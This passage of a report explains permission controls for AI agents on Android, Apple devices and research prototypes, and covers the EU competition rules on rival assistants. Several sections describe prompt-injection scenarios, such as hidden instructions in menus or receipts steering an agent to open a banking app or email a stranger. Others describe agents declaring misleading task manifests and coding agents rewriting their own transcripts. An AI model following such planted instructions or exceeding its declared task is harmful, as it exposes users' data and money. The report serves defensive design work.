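4. Android checks the assistant's identity and permission, any rule set by a company that manages the phone, and whether the function is switched on.
5. Android passes the request to the app, which does the work and returns a result.
6. Android records the call.

To call another app's functions, an assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which Google says Android grants only to authorised system assistants. An agent that a user installs from the app store can call functions in its own package but not those in the user's email app.

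Android also keeps a grant for each pair of assistant and app. The user can allow or deny access, and some grants can come preset in the phone's software. Android can identify which function the assistant is calling, but the grant doesn't distinguish between functions. If Ana allows Gemini to use an email app that offers both searching and sending, the grant covers both.

In the code that utzcoz examined, the log also has no column for the name of the function called. It records the assistant, the app, the time and the duration, and keeps them for seven days. It can also store a link to the conversation that led to the call and a label saying whether the user had asked for it, but the assistant supplies both in its request. They would help Ana understand an ordinary mistake more than they would help her investigate a hijacked assistant.

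### Computer Control

Many apps offer no functions for an assistant to call, so Google also built Computer Control, which lets an assistant operate an app through its screen without any changes by the app's developer. Google's first preview, in February 2026, covered selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and South Korea, on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones.

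Only an assistant that the phone maker has preloaded can use Computer Control, and it needs the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission. Android Authority found that Android grants this permission only to apps whose signing certificates are on an approved list. These limits leave independent agents with accessibility services, which are broader and less supervised, though an EU order would open the restricted features to rivals.

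Suppose Ana asks Gemini to reorder last week's groceries. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the main steps.

1. Gemini requests a session and names the apps it wants to control, up to a maximum of six.
2. Android displays a dialog asking Ana to allow this.
3. If she agrees, Android starts the grocery app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software.
4. Gemini takes a screenshot, decides what to do, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the order is ready.
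5. Gemini can hand the app back to Ana to confirm the payment, and she can take over herself at any time.

In the step 2 dialog, the user can give permission once or for all later sessions. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds 'Screen automation' on Pixel 10 for 'computer use'* reports that the settings in a test version of Android offered "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". In the code that utzcoz read, "Always allow" lets later sessions begin without the dialog. This suits Ana if she orders groceries every week, but it also lets the assistant start a later task without anyone confirming it.

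The virtual display lets Ana use her phone while Gemini works, without her calls and notifications interfering. The phone must be unlocked when the session starts, but an assistant can ask for the virtual display to stay unlocked afterwards. It could then keep working while the phone is in her pocket, when an ordinary permission prompt would go unanswered until she checked the phone.

She can also watch the agent work, because Android can copy the virtual display to a live view. When she takes control, Android can pass her touches back to the app. While Gemini is working, a notification that she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. If she opens an app that the agent is using, Android can warn her and offer to stop the task.

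### Keeping the agent inside its session

The strongest limits on Computer Control hold regardless of Gemini's output. Android can block the session from opening any app that Ana did not approve. If a restaurant's menu contained hidden instructions to open her banking app, Android would block the app even if Gemini tried to open it.

Which apps an agent can reach depends on the policy the phone uses. Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy* describes three versions in Android's code. The strict version allows only the apps named in the request, a relaxed version also allows apps with no icon in the phone's app menu, and the loosest allows almost everything. Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can reach only the apps the user has allowed, which matches the strict version.

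All three keep the agent out of the component that handles Android's permission dialogs, so an agent that needs Ana's contacts can't open the dialog in its session and press "Allow". The screen that approves Computer Control also guards against another app covering it to trick Ana into tapping. Roesner and her co-authors had designed against this trick in 2012.

Other safeguards are built into Gemini. Google says that Gemini starts automating only when the user tells it to and is designed to ask for confirmation before a purchase. Android receives a tap as a position on the screen, so it can't distinguish a tap on "Next" from a tap on "Pay". Gemini therefore has to recognise the purchase from a screenshot, and a misleading button or hidden instruction might defeat the confirmation check. Google also promised new defences against prompt injection but did not say how they would work.

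Under Google's guide, an assistant can automate an app once the user has given permission, although the assistant may limit which apps it works with. The guide includes no step for the app's developer to agree. Google therefore took the same basic position as Doubao's defenders, though with better isolation and a small initial selection of apps.

### What had arrived by December 2026

Google had said in February it wanted to bring both methods to more users and phone makers in Android 17. Android 17 included the framework, and its Android Open Source Project code contains the screen where users approve Computer Control, but access for assistants and app developers remained limited.

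| Feature | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Part of Android since version 16 |
| Publishing an app's functions for Gemini | Developer preview, by application, late November 2026 |
| Computer Control | In Android 17, for preloaded assistants |
| Gemini app automation | Announced as a beta on selected phones, February 2026 |
| Switches for automating individual apps with Gemini | Promised for later in 2026 |
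| History of assistants' activity | Available on Samsung phones with One UI 9; unclear on Pixel phones |

A history of an agent's activity matters because a live view helps only while someone is watching. Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard, a settings page showing which apps have used sensitive permissions, would "soon" list the AI assistants active in the past 24 hours and the apps they had used.

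Samsung has released a similar feature. *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* (Samsung, 2026) shows users how to choose an assistant, such as Google's, and view its actions over the past 24 hours or seven days. In Samsung's example, Gemini adds a reminder for an evening walk, and the user opens the log entry for details. Samsung notes that the available agents and activities vary by model and country.

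Progress on Google's own phones is less clear. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported that a test version at the end of August had a new page for agents, but the page was empty and the Privacy Dashboard history had not arrived. Google released the finished update on 10 November (Bonggolto, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, 2026), but it is uncertain whether it included a working history.

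A history of app names could show Ana that Gemini used her email app at ten o'clock, but she would also need to know whether it read, sent or deleted a message.

### The receipts through each route

Suppose Ana asks a preloaded assistant to find last month's receipts on her phone and email the total to her accountant. The assistant could call functions in her files and email apps, if they offer suitable ones, or it could operate both apps through the screen.

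| Step | Named function | Simulated input |
|---|---|---|
| Find the receipts | A search for files with a date and a type | Scrolling through whatever the files app displays |
| Enter the recipient | The accountant's address in its own field | Text typed into a box on the screen |
| Send the total | A request to send this message | A tap at a position on the screen |
| What Android can identify | The app, the function and the values | The app and the input |

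A call to the named function gives Android almost all the information it needs to enforce a narrow permission. Android could allow emails to the accountant and block all others, or show Ana the recipient in a dialog that the assistant can't alter. With simulated input, Android could identify the email app and the position of the tap, but it would need another model, or help from the app, to determine that the tap sends a message.

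Android doesn't yet use this advantage fully. The checks utzcoz describes cover the assistant, the app and whether the function is enabled, but they don't compare the recipient with Ana's request. If the assistant picks another contact with the accountant's first name, the call still passes the checks.

Functions can also be too broad. Google's sample email function accepts any search term and returns matching messages. An assistant looking for receipts could use it to search for "password" or "diagnosis". The messages it returns could also contain hidden instructions, and the model has to read the text however it arrives. The developer could offer a narrower function that finds only receipts, but it would be little use for other tasks.

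Even so, functions leave fewer ways for the task to go wrong. If the email app offers only search and send functions, the assistant can't use them to delete the mailbox or forward all future messages to a stranger. It might do either through the screen, because Computer Control limits which apps it can open but not which buttons it can press inside them. A screenshot of the inbox also lets the assistant see messages unrelated to the receipts.

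Ana can reduce the risk by pressing "Send" herself after the assistant prepares the email on the virtual display and hands over the app. If the email app offers a function for creating drafts but none for sending them, she would get the same protection without giving the assistant control of the screen.

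## Apple, the EU and access for rival phone agents, 2026

Android reserves AppFunctions and Computer Control for preloaded assistants such as Google's Gemini, and users can't extend that access to a rival assistant they have installed themselves.

The companies that control these permissions also make their own assistants. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that almost all phones in Europe run Apple's iOS or Google's Android, and that an operating system can limit what a rival's AI service does.

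Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law, requires the largest digital platforms, called "gatekeepers", to give other developers free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a gatekeeper may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them.

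Apple and Google are both gatekeepers for their phone systems, so if Google lets Gemini operate other apps, it has to let rival assistants do the same or justify the difference.

### App Intents and Siri AI

Apps offer actions to Siri through App Intents, Apple's action interface. *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, lists what a developer needs to test: whether Siri finds the right action, fills in its details, asks a follow-up question if something is missing, and handles errors and confirmations. If Ana's email app offered an action for sending messages, Siri could ask which of two contacts with the same first name she meant.

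In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant for iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. The assistant can use the actions that apps offer and a semantic index of the user's communications and other data, according to a press report relayed in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. A semantic index is organised by meaning, so it can help find a receipt whose file name doesn't include the word "receipt". Apple processes the data on the device or on its own servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute.

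Under the DMA, Apple can't keep this level of access for Siri alone on iPhones and iPads. This restriction doesn't apply to the Mac because Apple is not a gatekeeper for macOS (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Apple therefore planned to offer Siri AI to Mac users in the EU. Rival agents on a Mac can at least ask Ana for broad access through TCC.

### The Trusted System Agent

Apple proposed to put an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, between rival assistants and the phone. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the intermediary would let other assistants safely use the same features and capabilities as Siri AI.

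Apple has disclosed little else about the design. The *Financial Times*, quoted by Gruber, describes the Trusted System Agent as a software layer that would let rivals draw on personal information without full access to it. Apple (2026) outlined a similar idea in May, in its response to the Commission's draft rules for Android. In that proposal, a rival assistant would send its request to "an AI-native trusted OS agent", which would carry out authorised operations and protect the user against malicious or accidental harm. Users could summon the rival as easily as the platform's own assistant, and it would have equivalent screen space.

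With such an intermediary, Ana's assistant might request last month's receipts and receive only those files, or only the amounts, without having to search her phone. That access would be much narrower than permission to read all her files. But Apple's public descriptions don't specify what a rival would receive.

They also don't explain how the intermediary would determine what Ana wanted. She would speak to the rival assistant, so the intermediary might receive her request only through the program it was supposed to check. If hidden text in a receipt misled the assistant, the assistant could pass on the attacker's instruction as Ana's. The intermediary would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, with much of Siri AI's access to her phone. Apple could make the intermediary show Ana the recipient and the message before sending it, but that would bring back the approval prompt.

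Apple first proposed the Trusted System Agent to the Commission in November 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. It had not built the system by July 2026, because it wanted assurances from the Commission first, and Gruber still described the system as unbuilt in mid-August. Biehler (2026), in *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple and its internal assessments of the proposal. The Commission's competition department refused the request.

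### Two accounts of the refusal

Apple says it spent several months proposing solutions and the Commission accepted none of them. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, gradually over 18 months. Apple argues that without this intermediary it would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user's continuing oversight. On 8 June, Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get Siri AI with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27.

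The Commission says this decision was Apple's alone. Euronews (2026) quotes its spokesman as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". According to the Commission's Q&A, Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which the Commission considers illegal. The Commission also feared that a head start would let Apple use its control of the iPhone to gain a lasting advantage in the new market for AI assistants.

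Apple calls the arrangement a gradual rollout, while the Commission calls it an exemption. Both descriptions are plausible, since Siri AI would have had access that its rivals were still waiting for.

The two sides disagree more sharply about how much Apple had proposed. At a press briefing in June, Apple called its proposal quite detailed. A Commission official told the *Financial Times* that contact on the idea had been limited and that Apple had not explained how the agent would work beyond the general concept. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official was anonymous, but the Commission has also said in its own name that it received no concrete proposal.

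According to Gruber, the deadlock arose because Apple wanted to know, before building the Trusted System Agent, whether it would comply with the DMA. The Commission told Apple to build it first, and would then consult Apple's competitors and decide. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a system just for the EU and then learn that it was unacceptable.

Relations have since improved, at least in public. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June that both sides found constructive, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks as Siri AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). But in October Apple said it would not sell HomeView, a smart home display built around Siri AI, in the EU. It said it was working with the EU on a solution but gave no date (Charlton, 2026, *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European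 Union*). HomeView went on sale in seven other countries on 13 November. Siri AI had still not launched on iPhones in the EU by 5 December, according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026).

### The Android decision of July 2026

The Commission took a more formal route with Google. In January 2026 it opened specification proceedings, which give it six months to work out with a gatekeeper how the company must comply with the DMA. It published draft measures for Android in April and adopted the final ones on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the measures are legally binding, although courts can review them. The Commission can't impose fines in these proceedings, but if it later finds a gatekeeper in breach of the DMA, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide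 annual turnover.

The decision requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts them into four groups. Google may set eligibility conditions for five of the 11.

| Purpose | Open without eligibility conditions | Google may set eligibility conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press of the home button; always-on listening for a wake word | None |
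| Understanding the user's situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions |
| Acting in apps and the system | None | Structured on-device integration; screen automation; system integration, such as changing settings |
| Using the phone's resources | AI models built into Android; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background | None |

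Structured integration includes AppFunctions, and screen automation includes Computer Control. Google also has to let rivals act in Gmail, Calendar, Messages and five other Google apps. Ana's chosen assistant could send her receipt total through Gmail if it met the conditions and she agreed.

Structured integration applies only to tasks that both the user and the app's developer have made available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the developer's. Developers who refused to let Doubao operate their apps objected to much the same arrangement.

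Google must provide all 11 features for free on every manufacturer's Android phones. It can't put rivals at a disadvantage through unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra friction for users. Competition policy therefore covers the design of permission prompts. If Gemini needs one approval to start operating an app, Google would probably struggle to justify requiring three for a rival.

One oddity in the division between the table's two columns is that Google can require a rival assistant to meet security standards before it presses buttons in Ana's apps, but not before it receives a live feed of her screen. The assistant still needs Ana's consent for the feed, under the same conditions as Google's own services.

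### How a rival assistant becomes eligible

Eligibility conditions must be objective and apply equally to all companies. They may cover privacy, security and integrity, but Google can't add commercial requirements. The Commission's schedule allows about a year to set up the system.

1. By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms so that the Commission and other companies can comment.
2. By 1 May 2027, Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
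3. Google or an independent certifier assesses each assistant within four weeks of receiving its application.
4. By 1 August 2027, Google must open the features in Android 18. Support for several assistants listening for their own wake words at once can wait until Android 19, due by 1 August 2028.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, describes what Google may ask for. The assistant must be able to interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously, and must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The company behind it may have to show that it keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities and monitors how well its assistant withstands attacks.

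Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certifications, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

### Consent, vetting and control

In its response to the April draft, Apple argued that the Commission relied too heavily on consent screens, because a user would have to understand lasting, system-wide permissions held by several assistants and how those permissions might combine. Apple also objected that the draft would prevent Google from properly vetting apps that requested sensitive access. It called the plan "a large-scale security and privacy experiment on European users".

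The studies of Android's old permission lists and Claude Code's prompts support Apple's doubts about consent. An assistant with access to many apps is also harder for users to judge than a permission list or a single command.

The Commission replies that users will decide which assistants they trust and which features each may use, and that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. It also points to the eligibility conditions, which were missing from the draft. These partly address Apple's objection about vetting, but not its doubts about consent.

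Apple goes further and argues that only the operating system's maker has the incentive to protect the whole device. Apple and Google have strong reasons to keep their phones secure, but they also benefit if their own assistants work better than their rivals'. Refusing access to a rival's agent could serve both purposes, and an outsider might not be able to tell which one motivated the refusal.

In its criticism of the final decision, *Keeping the Gate* argues that the five restricted features are largely the ones that let an assistant understand a user's situation and act on it, so a rival can't match Gemini without them. It also argues that the Commission has handed back to Google some of the control it meant to take away, by letting Google set the detailed terms and oversee the certifiers. The paper adds that because whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" is a matter of judgement,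 the Commission will have to review certification decisions case by case, whereas it could test directly whether Google had opened a programming interface to rivals.

The commentary contrasts this with an earlier Commission decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. In that decision, the Commission said Apple could not choose which companies benefited from Article 6(7), and that a gatekeeper's trust in another company was too subjective to justify a restriction. The commentary concludes that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than headphones and smartwatches.

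That view would be reasonable, because a faulty assistant, unlike a faulty headset, could read Ana's messages and send them to a stranger. But that risk is a stronger reason to have somebody vet the assistants than to give a competitor so much control. Independent certifiers could reduce the conflict of interest if they developed their own tests, although Google would still approve the certifiers. The final decision also reduces how much Google must routinely publish about its progress, which will make it harder for rivals to spot unfair treatment.

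### Vetting the assistant as well as the request

Android's ordinary permissions depend on an app's identity and, for sensitive data, on whether the user grants access. Computer Control already adds a list of approved signing certificates, but only for preloaded assistants. Certification would let an assistant from any company qualify by meeting published standards, including standards for withstanding attack.

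This suits agents better than checking their signed code, because an assessor can also test the model behind the assistant and examine how its developer responds to new attacks.

The result may not stay accurate for long, because a company could pass the assessment in May and replace its model in June. Google would then have to require another assessment, which could delay security improvements, or rely on the company's own monitoring, which would leave the assessor vouching for a model it had never tested.

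Certified assistants will probably still follow some hidden instructions. Suspending one could limit how many people are affected, but only after Google had gathered evidence of a problem.

Certification also doesn't limit what an assistant may do once it has access, so a certified assistant could still email Ana's total to the wrong contact.

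## Research designs for task-based permissions, 2025 to 2026

To keep Ana's total from going to the wrong contact, a system needs a rule about that one email. Since 2025, researchers have tried to tie permissions to the task. Their designs differ mainly in who writes the rule: the user, a model that predicts the user's choices, or the agent, which has to declare its task before it starts. Apart from one group's examination of four released agents, this work consists of prototypes, experiments and designs that have not been built.

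### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that phone permissions fail for agents, whether users grant them at installation or when an app asks during use. An agent works out which data it needs from each request, so installation is too early to list them. One request may also require several pieces of data, and stopping to ask about each would defeat the purpose of automation. They still see a use for approval at setup, when a user connects an agent to an online account. For everything else, they propose a permission assistant that learns from the user's past decisions and makes later ones itself.

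To test whether people decide consistently enough for this to work, the researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with the tools a request needed, such as whether a tax service could have their social security number. They could choose to share the data every time, share it once and be asked again next time, refuse once and be asked again next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

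The researchers had a list of the data each tool required, and no participant's answers matched it completely. Oversharing was much more common than withholding necessary data. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was needed, and more than a third of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Within one area, though, the same person usually gave similar answers, and different people often agreed.

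The researchers used these regularities to build a predictor. A language model receives the user's earlier decisions and details such as age range and attitude to privacy. It also receives suggestions from a second program, which bases them on the decisions of people who gave similar answers. The researchers tested the predictor on answers it had not seen, from 181 of the participants.

The predictor made the right decision 85.1% of the time, but its wrong grants matter more for security. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants had said never to share. With no earlier decisions from the user, it was right 66.9% of the time and would have shared 30.6% of that data. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection because participants mostly chose to share, so a program that always shared would have scored 69% on the same data.

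Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the predictions the model was most confident about, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", which made up more than half of all answers. The predictor therefore had to match only firm, permanent decisions, and its accuracy is unknown for cases where people wanted to keep deciding for themselves. Wu and colleagues call the predictor a proof of concept and leave enforcement to other work. It also predicts decisions about kinds of data, so it might correctly let Ana's agent use her contacts without settling which contact is the accountant.

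### Rules that users write in advance

Users could instead write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background and who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

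One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Users write rules |
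|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, so few of the failures came from careless "allow" rules.

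All the actions involving private information were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 people in this group chose that rule. The others could not have known in advance that all these actions would be unrequested, and keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between this group and the people who approved everything remained, but the gap with the model-review group did not. Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. The three designs differed in several ways, the four categories were coarse, and nobody risked real money or data. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those with the weakest protection.

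Yan also built a prototype that applies such rules to real tools. A language model reads each tool's name and description and decides which consequences the tool can have. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced this to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. These errors didn't affect the user study, which used fixed classifications that Yan had checked.

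### Comparing designs with simulated users

Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a platform for comparing ways to divide permission decisions between a user and a system. They implemented six permission assistants and ran them in three scenarios, with software simulating three kinds of user.

One example is an agent that manages someone's email and receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender could be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. In tests, the user's input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could make the decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every situation. According to Yan, one of the six assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, and the tests showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one.

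Simulated users let researchers try many combinations, but they can't show how real people would answer. Brigham and colleagues stress that designers have to allow for realistic behaviour, including fatigue. They have made the platform public for further research.

### Permissions for a month or a flight

*AC4A* presents a prototype of the same name that focuses on enforcing permissions after someone has chosen them. Its permissions apply to things that matter to the user, such as a month in a calendar or a particular flight, rather than to whole apps.

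Developers arrange each app's resources in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission for a year includes all its months. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action "read" lets the agent see June's events but not change them.

Suppose an agent requests all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, and the user has granted read access to January.

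1. AC4A intercepts the request before it reaches the calendar.
2. A function written by the calendar's developer works out which permissions the request needs. It might round up to whole months and return "read January" and "read February".
3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted. The paper writes this step as `resource_difference(Need, Have) ⇒ Remaining`. Here, February remains.
4. AC4A allows a request only if nothing remains, so it refuses this one and can show the user what is missing.

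The subtraction may be cautious and leave too much, which would cause an unnecessary refusal but not unauthorised access. The function in step 2 is harder to check. If it returned only January for this request, AC4A would let the agent read the first half of February too.

AC4A applies the same permissions when an agent works through a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions, and AC4A covers any part the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. This gives finer control than macOS's TCC, which applies one permission to the whole browser. AC4A leaves parts of the page visible if the file doesn't mention them, because most headings, logos and menus don't need protection. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, denying access by default.

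They demonstrated the system on a simple game and then on a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet.

| What the agent tried | Permission it had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar for June | None at first | Blocked until the user allowed it |
| Read the calendar for July | Read June | Blocked |
| Add an event on 29 June | Read June | Blocked |
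| Book flight DL 1847 | Read all flights | Blocked until the user allowed that booking |
| Read the credit card details | None | Blocked |

AC4A produced the same decisions for programming interfaces and for the browser. The demonstration used permissions created by hand and deliberately triggered requests that AC4A should block. It is good evidence that the checks work, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would choose suitable permissions.

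Users can create permissions in a dashboard or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate. The system can also infer them from the task. An email app that treated recipients as resources could then let Ana's agent email only her accountant.

The researchers regard maintenance as the biggest practical problem. They could write a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign could break it. Some limits are also awkward to express. A rule allowing purchases under $200 would need its own branch in the tree. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a date could later delete another event on the same date.

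### An operating system without general-purpose functions

AC4A leaves the operating system unchanged. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose replacing it with AgenticOS, which would give an agent only the functions that belong to its declared task.

These designs start from the difference between what a user authorises and what an operating system exposes. Functions such as open() for files and connect() for networks do little harm individually, but an agent that has them all can combine them to do almost anything. AgenticOS would withhold these functions from the agent and offer more specific ones, such as reading a document the agent has declared or sending a message.

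Ana's task might run like this.

1. Before the agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured description of the task. The manifest lists the documents it may read, where the results may go, the tools it needs, and the steps a person must confirm.
2. A program called Weaver builds an environment with only the matching functions. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the environment contains no way to request it.
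3. The agent reads the receipts, adds them up and asks to send a message.
4. A layer called the Logic Shutter compares the request with the manifest. It also checks labels that record where the data came from, because an agent could misuse a series of individually permitted steps.
5. The system asks Ana to confirm if the manifest requires it. The paper gives sending email as an example of an act that may need confirmation.
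6. A gateway sends the message. It holds Ana's email credentials, which the agent never receives.

By contrast, the policies in Microsoft's MXC, which is already available, list files and servers rather than acts such as sending a message.

Zhao and colleagues present AgenticOS only as an architecture, with no implementation or tests. They acknowledge that ordinary software would not run on it without changes. Each request would also pass through several layers, making it slower than an ordinary system call. The team suggests moving suitable functions over gradually and keeping existing apps for work that people do themselves.

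The manifest is the design's main weakness. The security analysis assumes that it comes from a trusted source, but the agent submits it, and the agent may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. An agent could declare "data analysis" but contain code that scans the network, which Zhao and colleagues call intent drift. In a correctly built system, the scan would fail because the environment has no function for it. A manifest that listed slightly more functions than Ana intended would be harder to catch, because each extra function would look legitimate.

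### Operating system defences in four released agents

Pirch and colleagues asked how far existing agents use operating system defences. They treat the language model as an untrusted user, the runtime as the kernel, and tools as system calls. An agent's runtime should therefore remain secure when somebody tricks the model, just as an operating system should when somebody tricks a user.

The researchers chose four popular open-source agents that users run on their own machines. OpenClaw has the widest range of features, IronClaw focuses on security, and Nanobot has a small codebase. NVIDIA's NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. They compared the agents with nine operating system defences.

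None of the four agents isolates one tool's work from another's. Every tool's output goes into the same model context, where text from a malicious web page can influence the next tool the agent calls. On Linux, by contrast, two programs run by the same script can't read each other's memory. All four agents also check file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the check.

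The agents differ more in how they contain tools. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, limits its file paths and network connections, and prevents it from accessing credentials directly. IronClaw sandboxes some tools and has four broad permissions for them. Even NemoClaw lets someone register new tools or redirect a trusted tool to a different program. The agent would then call the replacement as if it were the original.

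In a case study, Pirch and colleagues found that several of the agents' protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. They conclude that established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some things people want agents to do remain insecure by design.

They recommend that each skill declare the permissions it needs. A skill is an add-on that describes how to do a kind of task, sometimes with its own programs. A weather skill, for example, shouldn't be able to read private email. They also think a runtime could give each tool only the data it needs for one operation, which would come close to a permission for a single step.

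A skill's declaration may still be a poor predictor of what the agent does. The skill only describes a way to reach a goal, and the model chooses tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it runs. Pirch and colleagues also expect users to tire of approving requests and grant too much access, as they did on phones.

### Recording who delegated what

If Ana's agent has a separate account, a log can show whether Ana or the agent took an action, but not which of the agent's tasks the action belonged to. If the agent sends a stranger a letter from Ana's doctor, the log does not show whether she asked for the message, approved it, or knew nothing about it.

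AgenticOS would make this delegation part of the operating system. When the system grants a permission, it creates a token tied to the agent's identity, the manifest and the chain of requests that led to the grant, so the agent can't reuse the token for another task. For each call, the system records the agent, the token, the policy version, the decision, and digital fingerprints of the data going in and out. If a person approved the action, it also records who they were and exactly what they approved.

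The record would be outside the agent's control, unlike the transcripts that Li and colleagues found coding agents could rewrite. It would also store the approval with the action it authorised.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an identifiable person must remain responsible for a money transfer, even though the system's record can establish whether an agent had permission to start it. They therefore want human confirmation to be a basic function of the operating system instead of a dialog that each app adds for itself.

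*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it and trace it afterwards. The study recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, Ana might allow her agent to send email in general, but her request today covers only one message. The study also recommends keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

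### From a request to a rule

A person or program has to turn the user's request into a rule, but ordinary requests leave out details the rule needs. Ana asked for last month's receipts and an email with the total. She didn't say whether the agent could attach the receipts, whether to look outside Downloads if some were missing, or which of two contacts with the same first name was her accountant. The resulting rule might be so strict that it blocks something she wanted, or so loose that it allows something she didn't.

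AC4A gives similar examples. An agent told to find a good flight might buy one, and an agent told to find room in a calendar might delete events. Wu and colleagues describe a travel tool that asks for "relevant" user data, which the agent's model may interpret more broadly than the tool's developer meant.

A model can fill in the missing details, but it may do so wrongly or inconsistently. Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools received different action labels on different runs. An attacker might also influence what the model fills in. If hidden text in a receipt leads the model to write a rule that allows emails to a stranger, the system will enforce that rule like any other.

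AC4A treats enforcing permissions and choosing good ones as separate problems, and considers the second one open. Its safer settings require the user to create the permissions or approve the ones a model suggests. In an automatic setting called YOLO, a model grants whatever the agent turns out to need, but the paper warns that this offers no security beyond a log.

The AC4A paper discusses Conseca, an earlier design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the rule. That model receives the user's request and the state of the system but no web pages, and ordinary code then enforces the rule. This should make the model much harder to deceive, but it doesn't help when Ana's own request is ambiguous.

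Wu and colleagues propose that the system act only on confident predictions and leave other decisions to the user. They add that the part of their predictor that compares users works with fixed kinds of data, so the wording of a request doesn't affect the comparison once the system has identified the data.

Zhao and colleagues point out that no program can work out the true purpose of every other program. AgenticOS would instead reject calls it didn't recognise, limit the functions available, and require a person to confirm high-risk acts.

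Each approach has tradeoffs. The survey in *How Agents Ask for Permission* found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, despite the variety of proposals.

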